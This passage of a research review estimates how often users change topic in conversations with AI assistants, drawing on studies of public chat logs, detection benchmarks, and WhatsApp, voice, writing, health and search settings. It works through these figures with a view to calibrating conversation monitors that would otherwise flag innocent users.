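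More recent programs do extremely well on some collections and poorly on others. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ten trained programs in *CobSeg*, including their own, which had the highest F1 on both DialSeg711 (0.98) and TIAGE (0.54). DialSeg711 consists of separate dialogues joined end to end, so its boundaries fall between unrelated conversations. TIAGE consists of casual chat in which people marked the topic changes by hand. Programs can find the artificial boundaries almost every time, but they have much more trouble with the changes people make as they chat. This may be partly because the annotators of casual chat were themselves unsure.

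### Asking a language model

*Beyond Continuity* tests whether general-purpose language models can recognise a pivot without special training. The Netflix researchers made each test conversation by joining the first few exchanges of one conversation to the opening of another, so they knew that the first user message after the join was a pivot. This avoids disagreement among annotators, but the test conversations include no stepwise transitions or returns to an earlier topic.

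One set of conversations consists of factual questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and the other of social chat between people playing personas. For each user message, the model had to reply, label the message as a pivot or a continuation, and list any earlier messages relevant to it. At a pivot, the list should be empty. The *over-carry rate* is the share of pivots at which the model listed at least one earlier message.

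| Model | Pivot F1, factual questions | Pivot F1, social chat | Over-carry, factual questions | Over-carry, social chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.70 | 1% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.81 | 45% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.55 | 0.63 | 78% | 96% |
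| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.37 | 0.50 | 3% | 20% |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.30 | 76% | 99% |

All ten models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so the table doesn't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do. Even so, the best of them, which were reasoning models that work through a problem before they answer, made few mistakes on factual questions. Most models did worse on social chat, perhaps because a new remark about someone's family or hobbies can seem to continue almost any friendly conversation.

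A low score can mean that a model misses pivots or that it labels ordinary follow-ups as pivots. The scores for continuations suggest that Phi-4 and Mistral 7B made the second error, although *Beyond Continuity* describes them as slow to notice pivots. About one message in eight was a pivot in the factual conversations, so a model that labelled every message a continuation would have an F1 of about 0.93 for continuations. Phi-4 scored 0.73 and Mistral 0.18. Phi-4's two scores imply that it labelled roughly four in ten ordinary follow-ups as pivots, and Mistral must have mislabelled nearly all of them.

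The same arithmetic suggests that GPT-4o found about nine in ten pivots and mislabelled about one in ten follow-ups as pivots. Since there were seven follow-ups for every pivot, only a little over half of the messages it labelled as pivots were correctly labelled.

Every model's pivot F1 rose at least slightly when the researchers put a phrase such as "switching gears" or "on a different note" before the pivot. In social chat, Llama's score rose from 0.55 to 0.77 and o3's from 0.76 to 0.86. Chatbot users have little reason to add such phrases, so the scores without them are probably closer to how a model would do on real chats.

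The researchers placed a single topic change anywhere from the second to the twentieth user message of a factual conversation, and most models were worse at detecting it the later it came. The decline was steep for models without reasoning and more gradual for the others.

Models that recognised a pivot did not always drop the old topic. GPT-4o mini had the best F1 score for detecting pivots in social chat, yet it listed earlier messages as relevant at every pivot. Gemma and Llama often did the same. The researchers did not test safety judgements, but a monitor built on such a model could interpret a harmless request in light of an unrelated earlier message.

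## How often do people change topic within a chat with an AI?

In public chat logs, roughly 10% to 20% of the messages people send after their first one start an unrelated subject. About 35% to 55% ask for something new, often on the same subject. These are estimates from four studies whose published figures can't be compared directly, because some are shares of messages, others are shares of conversations, and the studies define a new request differently.

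A *follow-up* is any user message after the first in a chat. Follow-ups are the natural unit for counting topic changes because the first message has no earlier topic to change.

### Who is in the logs

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) describes how researchers gathered most of the public collections of chats. WildChat comes from a free ChatGPT gateway on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Users agreed that researchers could record and publish their chats. The first large release runs from April 2023 to May 2024. A second, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, and its public version has about 3.2 million conversations after researchers left out the toxic ones.

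LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from April to August 2023, in which about 210,000 people tried 25 models, either in a demo of the Vicuna model or on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare different models' answers. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users posted on a sharing website. For the newer ShareChat collection, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025, *SHARECHAT*) searched the Internet Archive for links to conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public.

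The fifth collection comes from an experiment in *ThoughtTrace*, for which Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a site that finds paid research participants. Each participant chose two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with an AI assistant, noting why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Chuanyang Jin also led the earlier study in which GPT-4o compared WildChat follow-ups with the first request.

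| Collection | Whose chats | Conversations | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | Users of a free ChatGPT gateway | About 1 million | 2.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors trying out and comparing models | 1 million | 2.0 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who posted their chats | 94,145 | 3.5 |
| ShareChat | Users of five chatbots who published a link | 142,808 | 4.6 |
| ThoughtTrace | Paid participants with a task of their own | 2,155 | 4.0 |

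The first two averages are low because most of the conversations end after a single exchange, before the user can change topic. Jin and colleagues put the share of these conversations at over 60% in WildChat and over 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. If someone opens a new chat for every subject, the logs will contain several short conversations with no topic changes.

### New requests

The WildChat study by Jin and colleagues covers only conversations with at least two exchanges. Of all user messages in these, 27.07% were first requests and 40.40% were new requests. The remaining messages were second attempts at the original request, with or without feedback on the reply, and a few words of praise. To get the share of follow-ups, one has to leave out the first requests:

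40.40 / (100 − 27.07) = 40.40 / 72.93 = 55.4%

Huang and colleagues' figure of 36.4% needs no such correction, because they define a "new ask" as a self-contained request that is not the first message, and their three categories of follow-up add up to 100%. New requests therefore make up 36% of follow-ups in their study and 55% in the other, a larger difference than the published 36% and 40% suggest.

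Some of this gap comes from how much of the conversation the labelling model was given. In the WildChat study, GPT-4o received only the first request and the current message. Suppose a user asks about a Chinese phrase, then about the equation of a circle, and then for the circle's radius. The third message continues the second, but both are on a different subject from the first, so GPT-4o may well label both as new requests. A single topic change can therefore be counted as several new requests. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole conversation up to the current message and told it that a message is not a new ask if it contains words that depend on earlier context, such as "it" or "the second one".

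Conversation length also matters. Huang and colleagues used 350 conversations of five to ten exchanges, selected by keywords such as "essay", "budget" and "python". If people make most of their new requests early and then refine one thing, a sample of long conversations will contain a smaller share of new requests. In the WildChat study, 83% of user messages after the fifth exchange were second attempts with feedback, which leaves at most 17% for new requests. The runs of new requests therefore cannot have inflated the WildChat figure much later in conversations, though they may have done so in the first few exchanges.

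A reasonable estimate is therefore that 35% to 55% of follow-ups are new requests. The lower end suits long conversations and a strict definition of "new request", and the upper end suits a definition that also counts large variations on the same task.

### Why most new requests are not pivots

Huang and colleagues read fifty conversations and found three common types. In the first, the user supplies a long text and asks questions about it. In the second, the user works towards a single goal and corrects the assistant along the way. The third is a series of loosely related requests, each of which makes sense without the others. Conversations of this third type can contain many new requests without changing the subject.

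The table shows shortened examples from the two studies. Jin and colleagues used an invented pair, the poem and the capital of Japan, to show GPT-4o what a new request looks like. The other examples come from real users.

| Earlier message | Later message | New request? | Pivot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film | Outline an unmade Wes Anderson film | Yes | No |
| Does temperature affect the probabilities for the next token? | Does temperature affect the values before the final step? | Yes | No |
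| Write a tax calculator in Ruby | Write a simple chat program in Python | Yes | Debatable |
| Write a short poem about the ocean | What's the capital of Japan? | Yes | Yes |
| Give me 20 themes for a children's summer camp | Give me 20 more, and make them creative | No | No |

The temperature in the second row is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words. The user asked four questions about it and ended each with the same sentence telling the assistant to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. An encoder would probably place these messages very close together, although each is a new request.

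The film conversation has the opposite problem. After the requests about Nolan and Anderson, the user sent two messages that each contained only a person's name. Anyone who has read the conversation can guess that the user wants more unmade films, this time by or about these people. A program that compares messages one by one has only a name to compare, so it may well report a change of topic.

Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) found in *AMULET* that consecutive user messages differed in their "dialogue acts" about 73% of the time. A dialogue act is what someone does with a message, such as asking, thanking or giving feedback, so this figure is not a rate of topic change. In one of the paper's examples, a user says thanks and then asks which forms are typically required. If the user's previous message was a plain question, the added thanks change the combination of acts, even though the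 user is still asking about the same thing.

### Pivots

To count pivots, a study needs a category for requests that have nothing to do with what came before. Longpre and colleagues provide one in *The AI Observatory* (2026), a project to measure how people use AI. Their taxonomy describes what users want the assistant to do, what the request is about, and how each follow-up relates to the earlier task. For the last of these it has four labels, which Suh and Chang adopted, and the ThoughtTrace study uses the same four:

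- *Extend, deepen, or build on prior task*: the user takes the previous task further.
- *Re-attempt or revision*: the user tries the task again, often because the reply was unsatisfactory.
- *New variation*: the user asks for a related task from a different angle.
- *Completely new request*: the user moves to a different topic or context, unrelated to the earlier messages.

The last label is close to the definition of a pivot. The Wes Anderson film would count as a new variation, so these labels separate two things that "new request" covers.

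In the ThoughtTrace study, GPT-5.4 compared each follow-up with the user message just before it. Jin and colleagues report the results as shares of all user messages, of which 25.2% were first requests. Converted to shares of follow-ups, they look like this:

| Relation to the previous user message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the prior task | 57.0% | 76% |
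| Completely new request | 12.5% | 17% |
| Re-attempt or revision | 2.9% | 4% |
| New variation | 2.3% | 3% |

About one follow-up in six was a pivot, and there was one pivot for every two conversations. Extensions were already the most common follow-up in the second user message, and their share grew as the conversations went on. This held whether or not participants liked the replies. Even those who said an answer was too long or left something out usually continued the same task.

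Participants also seem to have changed subject without opening a new chat, even though a tutorial had shown them the button for it. If all 1,058 people had used one chat for each of their two tasks, there would be 2,116 conversations. The collection has 2,155, so few people can have opened an extra chat, yet it contains about 1,070 completely new requests. This suggests that people who move on to something unrelated tend to stay in the same chat, but the comparison is approximate because Jin and colleagues removed a small number of poor conversations.

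Participants sometimes explained in their notes why they changed direction. One wrote "Changing plan." Another switched to an unrelated question, apparently to test whether the assistant was really searching for its answers. Someone reading only the messages could easily find such a test suspicious.

### From conversations to messages

Suh and Chang report that the language model GPT-5.6 Luna found a completely new request in 14.2% of WildChat conversations, 16.7% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and 15.7% of ShareGPT conversations. The 17% from ThoughtTrace is similar but measures something different. The per-conversation percentages also depend on whether the total includes conversations with a single exchange.

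The four percentages are evidently shares of all conversations, including those with no follow-up. Every conversation with a follow-up should have at least one of the four labels, and many have several, so if every conversation had a follow-up, the percentages should add up to at least 100%. They add up to 90.8% for WildChat and 74.7% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, so at least 9% of WildChat conversations and 25% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations must have no follow-up.

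Pivots are much more common among conversations with more than one exchange, the only ones that can contain a pivot. If 60% of the WildChat sample is single exchanges, as in the full collection, about 36% of the remaining conversations contain a pivot (14.2 / 40). The same calculation gives about half for LMSYS-Chat-1M. For ShareGPT the figure is at most 26%, because at least 60.5% of its conversations have a follow-up that extends the prior task. Suh and Chang removed duplicates and repeated templates before drawing their samples. If this removed mainly single exchanges, the true figures for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are somewhat lower.

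The same data give a rough minimum for the share of follow-ups that are pivots. WildChat conversations average 2.54 exchanges, or 1.54 follow-ups. If 14.2% of conversations contain at least one pivot, there are at least 0.142 pivots per conversation, so at least 9% of follow-ups are pivots (0.142 / 1.54). The minimum is 16% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6% for ShareGPT. The true shares are higher because some conversations contain more than one pivot.

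| Study and collection | What it counts | Published figure | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, WildChat | New requests | 40.4% of user messages | 55% |
| Huang and colleagues, WildChat and ShareLM | New asks | 36.4% of follow-ups | 36% |
| Jin and colleagues, ThoughtTrace | Completely new requests | 12.5% of user messages | 17% |
| Suh and Chang, WildChat | Completely new requests | 14.2% of conversations | At least 9% |
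| Suh and Chang, LMSYS-Chat-1M | Completely new requests | 16.7% of conversations | At least 16% |
| Suh and Chang, ShareGPT | Completely new requests | 15.7% of conversations | At least 6% |

ShareLM, in the second row, is a collection of chats that Huang and colleagues used alongside WildChat.

The evidence is consistent with people changing topic in about 10% to 20% of follow-up messages. The rate may be higher in LMSYS-Chat-1M, perhaps because people testing a model try it on one unrelated thing after another. It may be near 10% or lower in ShareGPT, since people usually publish conversations that are worth reading, and a conversation that covers several unrelated tasks seldom is.

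Even with a modest rate of topic changes per message, many long conversations will include at least one. If each follow-up message had a 15% chance of changing the topic, independently of the others, 39% of conversations with three follow-ups would include a change, as would 80% of those with ten. Topic changes probably cluster in certain users' conversations, which would make the real shares lower. Even so, a monitor that flags a conversation for a single topic change would flag many long ones.

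None of these studies separately counts stepwise transitions. If a user drifts from a holiday itinerary to the local food and then to a recipe, each message extends the prior task and would count as an extension. The total number of topic changes, gradual and abrupt, must therefore be higher than the number of pivots.

### What the labelling models get wrong

Language models did all of this labelling, and their mistakes can distort the measured rate of something uncommon. In the Netflix researchers' test on factual questions, GPT-4o found about nine in ten pivots but also mislabelled about one in ten ordinary follow-ups as pivots. Suppose a model with these error rates labels 1,000 follow-ups, of which 100 are pivots. It correctly labels 90 of the 100 pivots and mislabels 90 of the other 900 follow-ups as pivots, so the study would report a pivot rate of 18% instead of the true 10%.

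GPT-5.4, which labelled the ThoughtTrace messages, is a newer model and probably makes fewer mistakes. If it finds nine in ten pivots and wrongly labels one in twenty of the other follow-ups as pivots, the true rate in ThoughtTrace is about 14% instead of 17%.

The labelling instructions could also have raised the count, because GPT-5.4 received the user's previous message without the assistant's reply. Suppose a user asks for a cheap dinner, the assistant suggests lentil soup, and the user then asks whether lentils contain much iron. The assistant's suggestion connects the two messages, but GPT-5.4 would not have received it. The model could also mistake a return to an earlier subject for a completely new request.

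Labels for whole conversations can be unreliable, as a study of task completion suggests. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had GPT-4o mini judge whether the assistant had completed the user's task, then judged 300 WildChat conversations themselves. They agreed with each other on 62% of them (kappa 0.25), and the model agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. They deliberately included many unusual cases in the sample, and estimate agreement of 72% and 81% across WildChat as a whole. Much of the disagreement came from conversations with no clear task, such as those in which the user says only "Hi". It is probably easier to judge whether a request is unrelated to the last one, but people as well as models will disagree about borderline cases like the two computer programs above.

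### Whose habits the logs record

WildChat is by far the most used of these collections, but a large part of it is not conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M open with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others. A program was probably sending the messages in many of these. The most common template, with about 200,000 conversations, has the model play a character called Zexy in a group chat for a video game. Another has it write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a third has it write long descriptions of films in Russian.

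Most of the templates appear in bursts after August 2024, so they affect the older WildChat-1M less. The Midjourney template is an exception, and the older logs have other repetition too. Suh and Chang removed about 40% of the conversations in the English part of WildChat-1M when they filtered out duplicates and templates. Duplicates and templates make conversations look more alike and probably shorter than those people type themselves. The rate of topic changes per conversation will tend to be too low if many conversations are single calls from a program. Rates per follow-up should be less affected, although someone who pastes in the same long instructions each time with a different film title may add new requests without changing the subject.

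The people who did type their own messages are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with logs from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's mainstream chatbot, and grouped users by the number of days they were active. They measured differences between groups with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups divide their conversations among categories in the same way and grows as they differ. WildChat users were most like Copilot's most active users, but still differed from them. For the kinds of task people brought, WildChat's divergence was 0.26 from Copilot's most active users and 0.34 from its least active ones. For subject areas, it was 0.19 and 0.28.

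On Copilot, the most active users also sent more messages per conversation, which gave them more chances to change topic. A typical user of a mainstream chatbot may therefore change topic fewer times per conversation than the heavy users whom WildChat's users resemble. Hicke and Tomlinson did not track topic changes within conversations, so it is unknown whether typical users also change topic less often per follow-up message.

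Suh and Chang's main experiment suggests that reweighting the data, for example by giving less weight to conversations about programming, would not be enough to correct for such differences. They trained a classifier to tell which collection a conversation came from, using only what the user had typed. With seven collections, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. With only WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to choose between, it was right 78.7% of the time. They then selected conversations from the two so that both had the same mix of tasks, topics, types of follow-up and lengths, and accuracy fell only to 74.9%. Users of the two services evidently write differently in ways that these categories do not capture. A pivot rate or similarity threshold from one service may therefore be wrong for another, even if people use both for the same things.

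ThoughtTrace avoids the problem of templates and has a known group of participants, but its setting was artificial. Participants were instructed to think of one daily task and use the chatbot to complete it, which probably discouraged them from changing topic. Jin and colleagues also warn that people who know they will have to explain their thoughts may form clearer intentions than usual. Participants were fluent in English, and most were young and had been to university.

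### How little individual users change

Hicke and Tomlinson give little reason to expect that people will gradually learn to keep each subject in its own thread, though some of this might matter less if they did. They followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months in 2024 and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. Users' sentence length, which they treat as a sign of complexity, rose by 6% to 10%, and the share of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much over the same period, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from people who had joined earlier. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

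The number of different kinds of task and subject area that a person brought to Copilot fell by roughly 10% to 30% between the first and last quarters. On WildChat, however, light and moderate users widened their range. The WildChat result is weaker evidence because Hicke and Tomlinson identified users by their internet addresses, which several people can share and one person can change. They also cite Zhu and colleagues, who found that WildChat users settle into a way of phrasing things within their first three to five conversations.

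These studies tracked people's habits across conversations. If changing topic within a conversation is a similarly stable habit, some people will do it often and others rarely. A monitor that treats topic changes as suspicious would then repeatedly flag the same innocent users.

### The missing distribution

None of these studies reports how cosine similarity between consecutive messages is distributed among benign users. Someone designing an embedding-based monitor would want to know this, because the monitor responds to similarity and the pivot rate is only an indirect guide to it.

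The ThoughtTrace study comes closest to measuring how often people change topic. Jin and colleagues embedded each user message and the next one, but they report distances between individual pairs only after using a procedure called UMAP to compress the embeddings into a viewable map. On this map, the median distance from one message to the next was 1.96, and a quarter of the distances were greater than 6.89. Most follow-ups therefore land fairly near the previous message, while a substantial minority land much further away. UMAP stretches some distances and shrinks others, so these numbers can't be converted into cosines.

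The WildChat study provides a rough figure for complete changes of subject. Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small encoder to compare 500 requests, each with its context, and found an average cosine distance of 0.865 between them. Two requests picked at random usually have little in common, so a user who jumps to something unrelated should produce a drift score of around 0.87 with this encoder.

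No matching figure exists for follow-ups that stay on the subject, many of which may also score high. The median user message in ThoughtTrace was 13 tokens, or about ten words. One of the WildChat users who wanted themes for a summer camp later wrote only "give me 20 more", which doesn't name the subject. If an encoder places such messages far from the ones they continue, the share of benign follow-ups with low similarity will be well above the 10% to 20% that are pivots. WildChat is public, so anyone with an encoder could measure that share.

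## How do the task and the interface change the picture?

Teachers in Sierra Leone who used an AI chatbot over WhatsApp started a new conversation with 66% of their messages. In the public chat logs, about 10% to 20% of follow-ups are pivots. Much of the difference comes from how WhatsApp stores messages and what the researchers counted, so the teachers may not have changed topics more often than other users.

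### One thread for everything

Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, analysed 40,350 messages that 469 teachers sent to a chatbot over 17 months. The chatbot appears as an ordinary WhatsApp contact and answers only questions about education. WhatsApp has no button for starting a new chat, so everything a teacher asks goes into one thread. The researchers divided these threads into conversations.

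1. Take a teacher's messages in order, with the replies, and open a conversation with the first.
2. If the next message came more than 48 hours after the last, close the conversation and open a new one, whatever the message is about.
3. Otherwise, ask the language model GPT-4o mini whether the message continues the open conversation, for example by referring to an earlier message or asking for clarification.
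4. If it does, add it to the conversation. If not, close the conversation and open a new one.

A closed conversation stays closed. A teacher who asked about fractions, then about a pupil's behaviour, then about fractions again would have three conversations.

The median teacher used the chatbot on only about one day a month, so the 48-hour rule must have opened many conversations. Teachers averaged 2.0 active days and 8.4 messages a month, so about 24 of every 100 messages were the first of the day. Only these can follow a gap of more than 48 hours. Even if all 24 opened a new conversation, about 42 of the other 76 messages (55%) must have opened one too.

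That 55% matches the top of the range for new requests in the public logs (35% to 55%), which is the fairer comparison. Björkegren and colleagues define a conversation as having a common goal, and 69% of the conversations were requests for facts or explanations, so two factual questions for the same science lesson could count as two conversations.

The model's mistakes may also have raised the figure. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) tested similar threading on students' group discussions. Agreement with human labels was acceptable but uneven. It was highest for remarks that explicitly linked to an earlier one and for pairs such as a question and its answer. A model with this weakness will sometimes separate a follow-up from its conversation when the link is not explicit. However, when Björkegren and colleagues prepared a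 sample of 100 opening messages, they discarded only two for continuing an earlier conversation.

In a survey of one group of teachers, 40% said they shared their phones with colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot. Some changes of topic therefore probably happened because a different person was typing, and a similarity score cannot distinguish this from one person changing topic. The threads were also long, averaging 86 messages per teacher. A rule that measures drift from the opening message would eventually compare a teacher's question with something the teacher or a colleague had asked months before.

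Some people use a chatbot this way even when they can start a new chat. A researcher on a large study of ChatGPT usage says that many people have a single never-ending conversation that jumps back and forth between topics. The team therefore classified individual messages instead of whole conversations, giving the model up to ten earlier messages as context. The researcher doesn't say how many people do this.

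### What a new-chat button changes

Suppose someone sends ten messages about five subjects, two in a row on each. If all ten go into one thread, four of the nine follow-ups change the topic, a rate of 44%. If the person sends the same messages but opens a new chat for each subject, there are five follow-ups and none of them changes the topic.

People differ in when they start a new chat. Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Space*, asked 24 people how they usually organise their chats, before giving them a new interface to try for five days. One usually works in "one long thread". Another keeps adding to a chat until it is so cluttered that they have to start again. A third splits a topic across several chats where possible. These questionnaire answers don't measure how often people change topic, but they show that chats and topics often don't match, since one chat can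 hold several topics or one topic can span several chats. One participant asks for a plan of a complex task in one chat and then opens a new chat for each part, so a new chat can continue an old topic.

Moving to a new chat can also take time. In earlier interviews by Amin and colleagues, one of eight heavy users said that copying everything into a new chat took about five minutes. Someone who might need the earlier material again has a good reason to ask an unrelated question in the same chat.

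Data from network engineers can be used to estimate how much the button matters. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) describes a chatbot given to 105 engineers who were building and running a large demonstration network for a trade show in Japan. Over two weeks in 2025, the engineers created 815 threads with 4,007 exchanges. The language model GPT-4.1 divided these into 1,267 topic segments. It was told to split a thread whenever a new topic appeared, but to keep exchanges together if the user referred back to earlier messages.

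Nakamura and Eguchi don't publish a rate of topic change, but their totals give one. A thread with three segments has two topic changes, so the number of changes is the number of segments minus the number of threads:

- Topic changes within threads: 1,267 − 815 = 452
- Follow-ups: 4,007 − 815 = 3,192
- Share of follow-ups that change the topic: 452 / 3,192 = 14%

The engineers also opened 710 threads after their first ones (815 − 105). If each of these began a new topic, the engineers changed topic 1,162 times in all, 61% of them by opening a new thread. Without a button for opening new threads, all 1,162 changes would have fallen within 105 long threads with 3,902 follow-ups, and 30% of follow-ups would have changed the topic instead of 14%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower than 30%, because some of the new threads must have continued an old topic.

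The same calculation for each group of engineers gives a surprising result.

| Group | Follow-ups that change topic within a thread | New topics begun in a new thread | Rate if each person had only one thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who designed the network | 13% | 74% | 36% |
| Junior engineers | 14% | 59% | 29% |
| Specialists from equipment vendors | 16% | 51% | 28% |
| All | 14% | 61% | 30% |

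The experts had the lowest rate of topic changes within threads but the highest rate overall, because they usually opened a new thread when they changed topics. The differences in the first column are small enough to be due to chance, but the table still shows that a low rate within threads can come from a habit of opening new ones. A monitor that counts topic changes within a thread would therefore partly measure how often people open new threads.

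Thread length also affects how many topic changes a thread contains. Junior engineers' threads averaged 0.64 topic changes, compared with 0.30 for the experts, mainly because they were longer (5.5 exchanges against 3.4). A system that flagged every thread with a topic change would probably flag the juniors' threads more often, even though the two groups changed topic at nearly the same rate per message.

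These topics are narrow. In one thread, an engineer asked how to configure a feature of BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes, on one router, then asked why a BGP connection was down on another company's device. GPT-4.1 counted this as a topic change because the device was different and the second message didn't refer to the first. An encoder might well place the two messages close together, since both are about BGP. In the longest segment, a junior engineer spent 42 exchanges setting up a switch, and asked about adding users, setting the time zone, enabling remote login and controlling access. GPT-4.1 counted all of this as one topic, even though the similarity between neighbouring messages could have dropped many times.

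### Memory and voice

Many chatbots can now retain information from one chat to the next. This could make topic changes within threads less common, because users lose less when they open a new chat. It could also make some harmless messages look more abrupt. If the assistant has kept last week's bread recipe, a user in the middle of a chat about tax can ask, "Should I use less yeast next time?" The question follows from the earlier chat, but nothing in the current thread explains it.

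*CORE* (2025), which proposes giving language models a lasting record of each task, describes users who pause a task and return to it hours or days later. This is plausible, but the paper uses it to explain why its design is needed and gives no data on how often it happens. It is therefore uncertain whether memory raises or lowers the measured rate of topic changes.

Voice assistants have more in common with WhatsApp. In *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice*, Jiang, Fu and Zhu (2026) point out that people who talk to an assistant often have no tabs or other visual way to organise their history. Topics drift, branch and come back within a single session, which existing systems usually store as one growing sequence. We might therefore expect more topic changes per thread than in a chat window, but Jiang and colleagues make these points to argue for their software and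 don't report a rate.

Voice also causes errors that typed chat doesn't have. A voice system usually treats silence as the end of the user's turn, so a bad connection can cut a sentence in half. When Jiang and colleagues simulated lost data, the rate of false interruptions was 46.0% without their software and 0.9% with it. The system can also transcribe background noise as speech. A monitor that compares transcripts would have to evaluate fragments and misheard words, which may have little similarity to the user's last complete sentence.

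An interruption does not necessarily make people change the subject. In *Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026), 48 people each had a short spoken conversation with an assistant about an everyday planning or reflection task. Partway through, a game took over the phone's screen and the assistant paused. Afterwards, participants almost always resumed the topic they had left, whether the screen showed a transcript or a short list of topics. But they had one assigned task and nothing else to do at the time, while someone who is cooking or walking has more reasons to bring up something new.

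People may also use voice for different things than text. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) compared text with two voice modes, one engaging and one neutral. Users of the engaging voice made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions than the other two groups, while text users drafted and edited documents more often. The researchers gave some participants daily prompts, which influenced what they talked about. Even so, a difference between voice and text in the rate of topic changes could come from the task as much as from the interface.

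### Writing

In writing sessions, about 20% to 26% of follow-ups ask for something on a new topic, according to *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 250,000 sessions from Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, all in English and with at least two user messages. GPT-4o labelled each message either as a new request, meaning a first request "for a new topic", or as one of eleven kinds of response to the assistant's work, such as changing its style or asking for more.

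Mysore and colleagues report an average of 1.6 new requests and 2.1 other messages per session for Copilot, and 1.6 and 1.9 for WildChat. If the first message of every session is a new request, that leaves 0.6 new requests among the follow-ups:

- Copilot: 0.6 / (0.6 + 2.1) = 22%
- WildChat: 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.9) = 24%

The range is wider than these two results because the published averages have only one decimal place. The share of pivots is probably lower, since some of the new topics may be closely related to the previous ones, such as a cover letter after a CV. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the labels and judged 79% correct for Copilot and 85% for WildChat. Most errors confused one kind of edit with another, which wouldn't affect the count of new requests.

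The median session had only one new request, so at least half of the sessions stayed on one topic. The rest must have averaged at least 1.2 further requests each. This fits the suspicion that topic changes cluster in certain conversations.

Similarity can also be low when the topic has not changed. Mysore and colleagues compared WildChat users' questions about a piece of writing with the assistant's reply just before each question. They measured similarity with the cosine of word counts, weighted to give rare words more influence, instead of embeddings. Similarity was lowest for professional documents, higher for summaries and technical texts, and highest for fictional characters.

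The reason seems to be what people ask. Someone developing a character asks about details already in the text and repeats names from it, while someone writing a professional document often asks what such a document should contain. In one example, a user preparing a review of an intern's three months at City Hall asks, "What else can I add for areas of improvement?" The question is on topic, but it mentions neither the intern nor City Hall. A monitor that used this measure with one threshold for all writing would flag people drafting work documents more often than people writing fiction.

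These Copilot sessions were all on personal computers. Mysore and colleagues left out phones because behaviour can differ between devices, citing earlier research that found web searches were less varied on phones. The writing figure for Copilot may therefore not apply to its mobile users.

### Health questions

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Better Health Conversations* that the assistant's behaviour also affects how often people change topic. They asked 130 people in the United States to discuss a health question of their own with two assistants, for at least three minutes each. One was an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other, the "Wayfinding AI", was a version they had trained to ask for details. Participants uploaded 112 conversations with the ordinary assistant and 119 with the Wayfinding AI.

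Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled each user message. It used the label PIVOT for an abrupt move to an unrelated topic and a separate label for related topics. In one example of a pivot, a participant asks what the Prevnar vaccine protects against and then whether type 2 diabetes is reversible. Sayres and colleagues report that pivots were relatively more common with the ordinary assistant, but they show the shares as band widths in a flow diagram and give no percentages.

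The difference makes sense given how the assistants replied. The Wayfinding AI asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, while the ordinary assistant asked no question in 90% of its first replies. A question such as "Have you had any recent infections?" gives the user something obvious to say next. A complete answer doesn't, so the user may move on to another worry. The instruction to talk for at least three minutes may have encouraged these topic changes.

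But people don't always answer such questions. In an earlier round of interviews with 11 participants, only one directly answered the assistant's questions. The others more often asked something else. One participant who had asked about the best diet for healthy hair went on to ask whether lack of sleep leads to vitamin deficiencies. A suspicious reader could mistake this for evasion. Participants explained that they had sometimes missed the questions, which could be buried in long replies, or hadn't thought they needed to answer them.

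### Search

Conversational search engines answer in sentences and let people ask follow-up questions. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied one of them, the Korean service Naver Cue:, in early 2024. It used GPT-4 to classify 2,061 pairs of consecutive queries from real users. In the most common follow-ups, users asked for additional information, replaced one condition with another, or added a condition, so most people seem to have continued the same search.

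One category is called "requesting unrelated information", but its share appears only in a bar chart, and it would be a poor measure of pivots. Kim and colleagues define it as a query whose intent or content is unclear, which is not the same as unrelated. They also told GPT-4 to prefer other categories when in doubt, and it left up to a fifth of the pairs unclassified. In this set of labels, GPT-4's choices matched human labels 71% of the time.

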